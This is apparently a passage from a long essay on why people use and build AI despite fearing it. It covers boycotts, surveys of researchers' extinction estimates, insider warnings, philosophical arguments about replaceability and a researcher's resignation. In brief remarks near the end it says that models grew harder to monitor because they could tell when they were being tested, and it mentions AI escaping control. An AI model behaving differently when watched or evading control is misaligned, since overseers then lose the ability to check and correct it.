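She would need at least $45 to leave the platform by herself, because leaving takes her from −$15 to −$60. The usual method would therefore record the platform as worth $45 to her. But she would pay up to $15 for everyone, including her, to leave, because that would take her from −$15 to zero. The $45 measures how much worse off she would be leaving by herself than staying, so it doesn't show whether the platform makes her life better.

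Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The experiments involved real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited the students. Once the researchers counted the harm of being left out, both platforms made the students worse off. An earlier version of the paper, published in 2023, reports that large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

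The difference between the two prices matters because companies and politicians often treat use as a sign of approval. A student in the trap opens the app every day and would refuse a modest payment to delete it, yet she would vote to abolish it. She already thinks the app is harmful, so persuading her of that wouldn't make her leave. She needs a way to get the others to leave with her.

These experiments were about social media, so it is only a hypothesis that AI tools create the same trap. The British student survey gives a rough idea of how many students might be caught in it. In that survey, 16% said AI had made their experience worse and 94% had used it for assessed work, so at least 10% must be in both groups. These students are the most likely to be trapped, although some may dislike what AI has done to their course and still be glad to have the tool.

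A social network like Instagram is nearly worthless to someone whose friends have all left, but a chatbot can explain calculus to a student even if nobody else has one. Many people would therefore probably want to keep chatbots if they could choose for everyone.

Students who use AI only because their classmates do could find it harder to stop than students who use Instagram for the same reason. If a whole class left Instagram, few students would have a reason to go back alone, but if the class gave up AI for essays, the first student to return to it would have the greatest advantage. The class would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and would need supervised exams or some other way to enforce its agreement.

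Researchers could test whether pressure to keep up explains part of students' AI use by asking how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term, first alone and then together with everyone on their course. If the second amount was much lower, the pressure would explain part of their use. If it was negative, they would pay to have the whole course go without AI.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

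Users did organise a mass refusal in 2026, but it targeted one company. The QuitGPT campaign began in January and asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly for political reasons. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* cites as reasons donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the US immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants.

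The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon around the end of February. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), US uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app rose by 295%, to almost four times the usual number, and US downloads fell by 13%. The people who uninstalled it may still have been a small share of all users.

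The campaign's own totals are hard to interpret. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that the campaign claimed 1.5 million pledges to delete the app by 5 March, about one in 600 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. A later claim of 2.5 million included people who had only shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

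Pledges and uninstalls don't measure how many people stopped paying, or how long they stayed away. Some may have deleted the app but continued in a web browser, or come back a month later. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, and Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) puts the Pentagon contract at $200 million. For the boycott to cost OpenAI that much revenue, about 830,000 subscribers would have had to stay away for a full year. People with free accounts wouldn't count towards this total. OpenAI would save the cost of answering their questions, though it would have fewer users to show investors.

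According to the Fortune headline, Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store during the boycott. Many people were evidently willing to change chatbots when a similar one was a few taps away. They gave up very little, unlike someone who stops using AI altogether. Such a boycott can reward a developer for behaving better than its rivals, which is what Amodei's "Race to the Top" requires. It does much less to slow AI down, because the money moves from one frontier developer to another.

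Few people seem to avoid chatbots mainly in protest, though the evidence is thin. In its February survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults who didn't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of privacy and accuracy. None of the five reasons was about harm to society, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots on principle.

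### What developers gain from worried users

An AI company earns the same from a worried subscriber as from an enthusiastic one. At a firm studied by He and colleagues, spending on Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. For a firm with 300 developers, that would be a rise from about $150,000 to $3.1 million a year. This revenue helps AI companies pay for computing power and persuade investors that the next model will sell.

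Developers also learn from users' questions what people want from AI and where it fails, and some train later models on users' conversations if their settings allow it. Better models then attract more users, and AI becomes harder to do without at school or at work.

This growth doesn't necessarily mean that people want more powerful AI, though developers can cite it as proof. The surveys suggest that people want help with today's tasks, but nearly two-thirds of Americans think the technology is advancing too fast. Someone who pays for a chatbot can't fund the present model without also funding the training of its successor.

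### Wanting the tool and stricter rules

Worrying about AI and using it may not be contradictory. A driver can want lower speed limits and still drive to work. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, mostly before the newest AI agents existed. According to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 66% used AI regularly, 83% expected it to bring a wide range of benefits, and 70% thought it needed regulation. So at least 36% both used AI regularly and thought it needed regulation.

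This position is reasonable, especially for people who fear future systems more than the chatbot they have now. They may think that a law would make everyone safer, while giving up AI themselves would only lose them time. But they may wait a long time for the law. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively.

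The objection is less convincing for people who think they personally ought to use AI less. They are acting against their own judgement, in the way philosophers discuss. Most of these surveys can't identify such people, because the questions are about how respondents feel about AI, not whether they approve of their own use of it.

Stephenson and Armstrong asked students which uses of AI they had tried and which they considered acceptable in assessed work. Across all the uses in the survey, the share who had tried a use and the share who considered it acceptable differed by an average of four percentage points. For example, 25% had edited AI-generated text and put it into assessed work, and 23% considered that acceptable. For unedited text, the figures were 12% and 15%.

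These totals suggest that most students could be doing only what they think is acceptable. But the 12% who handed in unedited text may not all be among the 15% who approve of doing so. Comparing each student's two answers would show how many did something they consider unacceptable.

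## Do the people who build AI believe in the risk?

The puzzle of why people build AI despite its risks depends on whether they believe their work could kill everyone or cause people to lose control permanently. That belief is more specific than a chatbot user's worry about AI, which may not involve any particular danger.

There are four rival views on whether the people who build AI believe in the risk. The belief may be sincere and widespread. It may be confined to certain companies or to safety teams, while most other engineers ignore the risk. Companies may claim to believe in it for publicity. Or people may sincerely estimate the risk at, say, 10%, but hardly let that affect their daily work.

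### What AI researchers in general think

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

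In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The English wording comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which quotes the survey. The other 2023 figures in the table come from AI Impacts and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey.

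| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, with three wordings combined |

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. In 2024, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

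The response rate was 10%, so worried researchers could be over-represented. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 34% rather than the reported 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. When AI Impacts posted its 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation described the survey as being about AI progress, not AI's dangers. But selecting people by their interest in the danger can make a large difference. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk put the risk at 50.5% on average before the event began.

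The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. In 2024 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The questions are so similar that a gap of 56 years suggests many respondents had no settled view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says it keeps asking several versions of some questions because it knows that wording affects the answers.

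By contrast, when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?", only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, other misuse in 9.9% and misinformation in 8.8%. The alignment or control of AI came up in 4.0% and human disempowerment in 1.0%, so at most 8.4% of the answers mentioned either of these topics or existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers and describes the survey, doesn't give a response rate.

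The two results are compatible. A homeowner may accept that her house could burn down and still worry most about the mortgage. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns when it asked about particular scenarios for the next 30 years. Of its respondents, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

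Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer but much smaller poll by the publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

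None of these surveys set out to sample the staff of frontier developers. AI Impacts thinks these staff are probably under-represented among its respondents, because their employers now publish less in the places where it recruits. Karanam reports that existential risk came up about equally often in industry and academia, but "industry" includes thousands of companies that will never train a frontier model. The surveys suggest that many AI researchers consider a catastrophe possible but few consider it their main concern. They can't show whether the same is true at OpenAI or Anthropic.

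### What people at frontier developers say

Most of the evidence about these companies comes from people who chose to speak. The best-known statement is Hubinger's reply to Coxon, quoted at length in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but gave his estimate of the chance, more than 10%, as a personal view. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, he also said the risk from present models was low.

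Hubinger's figure is far more alarming than the similar-sounding median in the AI Impacts survey, because he was talking about everyone dying within ten years. The survey question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

Conversations that employees didn't expect the public to see give some support to his "we". The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report, quotes messages from an internal Anthropic chat. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote about Coxon's warning. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". A dozen employees described similar discussions at OpenAI, Meta and Google, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. This is good evidence that the concern is sincere and extends beyond Anthropic, but people who join such discussions are probably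 more worried than those who don't.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

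SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* explains that Palisade approached its own contacts for the interviews, and that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and the only interviewee from Anthropic had already left the company. Palisade, which broadly agrees with Coxon, had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them. The series therefore shows that people with inside knowledge hold these views, but not how many of their colleagues do.

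People outside safety teams worry too. Coxon worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the July letter about slowing AI development and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks", as ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports. But his statement doesn't mention extinction, and someone could sign the letter out of concern about cyberattacks or unemployment, so a signature alone doesn't show that a person believes AI could cause extinction.

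### The people who laughed

Some insiders think the extinction warnings are absurd. When the BBC asked people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, replies included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, Mesazhi's Albanian summary of the BBC report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

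Fraser's objection is fair against anyone who claims disaster is certain. It is weaker against Hubinger, who thinks extinction in the next decade is less likely than not. The former OpenAI employee's complaint is harder to answer, because a person who gives a probability for an event should be able to describe some ways it could happen.

People who joke about AI risk may still believe in it. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and then founded a company for AI safety research, told the BBC that people joked partly because the warnings were so old. He said the idea that AI would kill everyone hadn't just occurred to employees of AI companies the previous week. They were used to discussing it over lunch, though it shocked the public.

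The BBC spoke to only a few people, so its report has the same weakness as Palisade's videos. Together, they show that some people who build AI believe in the danger and some don't. There is strong evidence that safety researchers' concern is sincere and serious. Far more engineers have said nothing in public, and the evidence is too thin to estimate even roughly what percentage of them share that concern.

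According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" but that Anthropic's staff understand them.

### Whether the warnings are publicity

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology sound powerful. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru suspects "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve its own interests. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing.

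Warning about AI's dangers could benefit the company that does it. Investors may reason that a machine capable of ending the world must also be capable of earning a great deal of money. A company that talks about danger can recruit worried researchers who would refuse to work for a careless one. New safety rules may also cost a small competitor more than it can afford. Anthropic's warnings didn't stop investors from valuing it at more than a trillion dollars.

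The history of the warnings counts against the idea that AI companies invented them. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that researchers with nothing to sell were warning about superhuman AI years before these companies existed. It also quotes Altman writing in 2015, before ChatGPT, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

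In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Coxon writes that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear privately. If their warnings were mainly advertising, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Yudkowsky and Soares' website cites Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress as an example of such public restraint, because he listed worries such as privacy and disinformation but left out the threat to humanity's existence. But he wrote in a blog post that year that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", so what he said may have depended more on his audience than on any overall plan to frighten or reassure people.

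Acts that require sacrifice are better evidence of belief than words, but some require less sacrifice than they appear to. One example is a warning of catastrophe in a document for investors, which appears to go against the company's interest. Companies routinely list remote dangers in these documents because shareholders may sue over one that was left out, so the lawyers would include the warning even if no executive were worried about it.

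People who resign can lose much more. Coxon gave up his unvested equity and, according to Stanciuc, said he was leaving the industry. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, said he had turned down offers from other AI companies. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he believed what he wrote. He did gain fame, since his post drew over 110 million views, but he couldn't have counted on this, and fame is a risky substitute for Anthropic shares.

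Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of what she says because the laboratory pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Her salary gives her a reason to make the technology sound impressive, but also a reason not to call her employer's main product a threat to everyone's life. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is unlikely to be advertising, because the company's selling point is safety.

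The publicity explanation therefore accounts poorly for what safety researchers believe, but it accounts better for companies and their leaders. A company can employ people who are sincerely afraid, let them speak when that helps the company and discourage them when it doesn't. Altman's early writing and Amodei's statements from 2017 make it hard to believe that either man made up his concern to sell shares, but they don't show how strongly either feels it now, or whether he would express it as often if doing so were bad for business.

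### What a stated 10% means

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. There are no known cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate how often they die out. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the foundations of today's AI, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Such an estimate is a judgement, but it can still be sincere, and people can reasonably take a danger seriously without knowing the exact odds.

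Two engineers who both put the risk at 10% may mean different things. One may have followed a step-by-step argument for how AI could escape control, while the other may mean only that she can't rule it out. Axios reports that at an AI laboratory the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The second engineer has less reason to change her life because of her estimate, and might say 2% or 20% if asked again next week.

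An engineer who resigns from an AI company gives up her salary and remains in almost as much danger as before, because AI could harm her wherever she works. People often compare the risk with that of a flight whose head of safety gives it a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Nobody would board that flight, but passengers can avoid the danger by staying at the airport. Fear for her own life is therefore a weaker reason for the engineer to leave than the comparison suggests, though she might still refuse to help put other people at risk.

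A researcher's estimate of the risk doesn't determine what she should want others to do. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If 51% thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% and 63% chose the current pace or a faster one, at least 14% of respondents must have done both. Some of them may think that the benefits justify the risk, or that a slowdown wouldn't reduce it. Others may never have compared their two answers.

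People can believe AI is dangerous without acting on that belief, even when they have no financial stake in AI. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults, and 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Most of them had no shares in an AI company to protect, yet there was no sign that half the country had changed how it lived in response.

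The reaction to the Hugging Face attack suggests that some AI researchers had also believed in the risk without feeling it much. The arguments about losing control were years old, and many staff already accepted them. After the attack, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and the investor Roy Bahat told the New York Times that researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". They may simply have raised their estimates of the risk because of the new evidence. But an incident in which nobody died should hardly have transformed the outlook of someone who already took a 10% chance of extinction to heart.

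### What would show that the belief guides action

The private lives of people who build AI are weak evidence of whether they believe in the risk. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years works out at just over 1% a year, several times the usual risk of death for a 30-year-old in a rich country. That is frightening, but it leaves a 90% chance that extinction doesn't happen in that time, so an engineer can believe in the risk and still save for retirement.

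Choices at work are better evidence of belief than stated estimates of the risk. Researchers could offer engineers hypothetical jobs that differ in pay and in how much authority the safety team has to stop a release. Engineers who put the risk at 25% should be willing to give up more pay for a safety team with more authority than those who put it at 1%. If both groups made the same choices, their estimates would seem to have little influence on what they do. Real job changes would be better evidence still, especially if people moved soon after revising their estimates and their pay stayed the same.

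Even people who act on their belief in the risk may stay in the industry. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both appear to take the danger seriously, but they came to different conclusions about where they could address it.

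## Does it matter if one person or one company refuses?

Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he thinks his work there reduces the risk. An engineer who makes models more capable can't claim that as easily, but she may believe the company would replace her if she left. If she's right, resigning would cost her a lot of money without protecting anyone. Her argument, "if I don't, someone else will", depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or company refused.

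The argument for staying combines a factual claim, that a replacement would turn up for anyone who left, with a moral claim, that taking part is therefore acceptable. Even if the factual claim is true, staying could still be wrong.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams tested the argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart in 1973. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man says the research will continue whatever George decides, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival without scruples who would pursue it more zealously.

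A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that utilitarianism makes this answer look obvious. Under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent, including his rival's zealous work, as for what he does himself. Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that George's opposition to these weapons was part of who he was. In his view, requiring George to set that opposition aside whenever other people's plans change the calculation is an attack on his integrity, meaning his ability to live by his deepest commitments.

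Integrity can give George a reason to refuse even if his refusal changes nothing. But his integrity does little for the people the weapons might kill, who would be safer with a reluctant chemist in the job. Integrity also doesn't require every worried AI employee to resign. If Nanda's deepest commitment is to reducing the danger, and his job lets him do that, he could keep his integrity by staying.

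### Small shares in a large harm

An engineer might also say that her contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover examined both excuses in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people and each take one villager's lunch. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. The villagers again lose their lunch, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone.

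Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch, as before. Otherwise people could excuse any harm by dividing it finely enough. This answers an engineer who says she only maintains the training software, but not one who says somebody else would maintain it equally well. Glover, who judged actions largely by their consequences, thought this second excuse could sometimes be valid, but that judging it requires counting side effects, such as the example a person sets for others.

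In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that dividing a harm or benefit among the people who cause it can mislead. Suppose four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives, but you should save the ten, because you are replaceable on the platform and the miners will survive without you.

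Parfit also described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. By the same reasoning, two companies that would each build a dangerous system regardless of the other can't both escape blame by saying that the other would have built it anyway. But neither company can use this principle to work out what it would achieve by dropping out alone.

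He also warned against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resignation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about an agreement that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that chance is worth 8,000 lives on average. But the same resignation might have a similar chance of doing harm, perhaps by removing a cautious person from a decision that mattered. When both chances are this small, nobody can be confident which is larger.

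### What one resignation removes

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied this reasoning to jobs in a 2014 paper, "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference". He argued that someone who takes a well-paid but morally controversial job and gives away much of the pay may do more good than someone who works for a charity. His reason was that if they turned the job down, someone else would do the same work and probably keep the money. In a later article, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd advised against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even where the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

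How much a refusal achieves depends on how good the replacement is and how likely the company is to find one. Suppose an engineer resigns, the company replaces her with probability 0.8, and the replacement is 90% as productive. On average, the company recovers 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of her output, so her refusal removes 28%. In general:

share of output removed = 1 − pq

Here p is the probability that someone replaces her, and q is the replacement's productivity compared with hers. In George's case p is 1, because the rival will certainly take the job, and q is greater than 1. If the rival works 20% faster than George would, the result is −20%, so George's refusal speeds up the weapons research.

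An engineer who says her refusal would make no difference is assuming that someone equally good would certainly replace her. The high pay at frontier developers is a reason to doubt this. OpenAI would be unlikely to give its staff so much stock if equally good people were readily available. Competition for a fixed group of experts could also push pay that high, even if they were interchangeable. But then her replacement would probably come from a rival company, which would lose that person's work.

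The table includes the job the replacement left. It sets the first engineer's output at 100 units and the replacement's at an assumed 90 wherever she works.

| Where the replacement comes from | Average loss to AI development | Average loss to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Outside AI | 28 | 0 |
| A rival developer, which refills her post from outside AI on the same terms | 48 | 0 |
| A rival developer, which can't refill her post | 100 | 0 |
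| An independent safety organisation | 28 | 72 |

In the third row, the first company still loses only 28 units, but the rival loses the other 72. In the last row, the engineer's resignation slows AI development a little and safety research much more. By the same calculation, if a safety researcher like Nanda leaves, the 28% that disappears is safety work.

The sum counts output but not how careful each engineer is. A replacement who is 90% as productive but never questions a deadline could make the company more dangerous, especially if worried people leave and only unworried people apply. The sum also leaves out what the engineer does next, which could be worth more than the 28%.

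A public refusal can also influence colleagues. If it makes each of 1,000 colleagues 0.2 percentage points more likely to leave, two more will leave on average, and at 28 units per departure the total loss rises from 28 to 84. The company will also struggle to replace specialists if many leave together. If p fell from 0.8 to 0.3, each departure would remove 73% of a person's output. OpenAI's staff had this kind of power when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

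### How people use the excuse

In their 2013 paper "Morals and Markets", Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how far markets weaken moral restraint. Participants could earn money by letting a mouse die. The mice were healthy surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, so a participant who refused the money saved a mouse.

In one experiment, 45.9% of people who decided alone accepted €10 to let a mouse be killed. Other participants traded in markets, where a buyer and a seller could split €20 by agreeing on a price, and a mouse was killed if they made a deal. In markets with one buyer and one seller, 72.2% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In markets with seven buyers and nine sellers, 75.9% were.

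Sellers in the larger market could excuse a trade on the grounds that they were replaceable. At most seven mice could die in a round, so if one seller refused, another might make the deal instead. When a seller faced a single buyer, refusing certainly saved the mouse, yet nearly as many of those sellers traded. Replaceability therefore can't explain most of the difference between deciding alone and trading.

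Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir also doubted that markets explained the difference, because the people who decided alone had chosen once, while the traders had ten rounds. In "Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?", published in 2023, they reproduced the original difference and then added versions that separated trading from repetition. They concluded that repeated play had caused the decline. Their result may be more relevant to AI than the original one, because an engineer at a frontier developer decides whether to take part every week, not just once.

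Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber looked more directly at the feeling of making no difference in "Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes" (2020). Some participants chose alone between money and the life of one mouse. Others chose at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money, so a member's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven refused too.

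If each of the other seven people had a 45.9% chance of taking the money, the rate among people deciding alone in the earlier experiment, the chance of all seven refusing would be 0.541⁷, or about 1.4%. One person's refusal would then save 8 × 1.4% = 0.11 mice on average, compared with one mouse for a person deciding alone. Participants in groups were significantly more likely to take the money, and a main reason was their beliefs about whether their own choice would matter. The effect grew when people repeated the experiment.

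These participants were partly right, because refusing did achieve less in a group. But the group's rule also made accepting the money more dangerous, because one person could cause the deaths of eight mice. An AI race is similar in some ways if one careless company can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. A careful company's refusal then achieves little unless all the others refuse too.

Bartling and Özdemir tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in a 2023 paper, "The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets". They varied whether a selfish option would pass to another participant if the first one declined it. People were more likely to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place, but only if no social norm classed the action as immoral.

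Building frontier AI looks more like the situation without a norm. Some researchers think it is reckless and others think it is a duty, so an engineer can find respected colleagues on either side. If the profession came to see the work as shameful, more engineers might refuse to do it, even if companies could still replace them just as easily. However, these experiments involved small sums and brief encounters, and a norm that held in them may not hold when someone is offered a few million dollars.

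### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon tried to change what his colleagues regarded as acceptable. Nolan reports that Coxon asked them, in the post announcing his resignation, whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions".

He was a 27-year-old mathematician from Britain who had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. His work made models more capable, so he couldn't defend it as safety research. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, also attacked the idea that a company should enter the race to speed up alignment. He thought this required extraordinary confidence that there was no better option, and that a private company should not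 start such a gamble from its internal chat.

He was more hopeful about cooperation, and thought incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American developers more feasible. He suggested avoiding a global race through costly measures such as a temporary ban on some advances in capability, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

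Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would later force it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He left because of the pressure to race combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring models. They were harder to monitor partly because they could tell when someone was testing them.

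His resignation is therefore evidence of where he expected the race to lead, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had broken its promises. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower". According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he thinks he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private.

### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

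Coxon's Anthropic shares would have begun to vest after six months, so he lost all of them by leaving after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could be worth a great deal if the company lists in 2027 as planned. He hasn't disclosed how many he has.

At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up the money. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" but answered, "I like money, bro." According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he added that he would donate it if he thought for a moment that doing so "would change anything".

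This was close to the excuse he had asked his colleagues to reject, and it was weaker for him than for them. A company can replace an engineer, but if Coxon kept his money, probably nobody else would donate the same amount. He soon changed his mind, and by 19 November he had promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, though he had not yet said which, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

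The OpenAI shares made losing the Anthropic ones easier to bear, but they also gave him a reason to keep quiet, because a successful campaign to slow AI down could reduce their value.

Coxon wasn't sure he should have left. He told the Stanford audience that he could have more impact "by staying and doing safety research", and that he might go back. The replacement sum helps explain his doubt. By leaving pretraining he removed some work he considered dangerous, but moving to a safety team would have done the same. Resigning was better only if his public protest, or whatever he did next, was worth more than the safety work he could have done inside.

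### What followed and what he caused

Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's account, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Within days, the heads of rival developers said AI development should slow down.

The Hugging Face attack, the employees' July letter and Pachocki's warning all came before Coxon's post, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training. Hindustan Times writes that Coxon "lit a match to a growing pile of concerning developments".

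His clearest effect was to prompt the statements by Hubinger and Marks, who were replying to him. He probably also made far more people aware of a debate that had mostly taken place inside the industry. It is harder to say whether he changed the companies' plans. Their leaders may have spoken sooner because of him, but they had other reasons to speak, and Amodei could have been planning his essay already.

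Coxon also had help. He says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Non-profit groups that had long warned of catastrophe quickly spread his message. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) calls the resignation part of an orchestrated media strategy by a movement that Coxon had belonged to before he joined either company. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. A protest planned to attract attention can still be honest, but its effect is harder to credit to one man.

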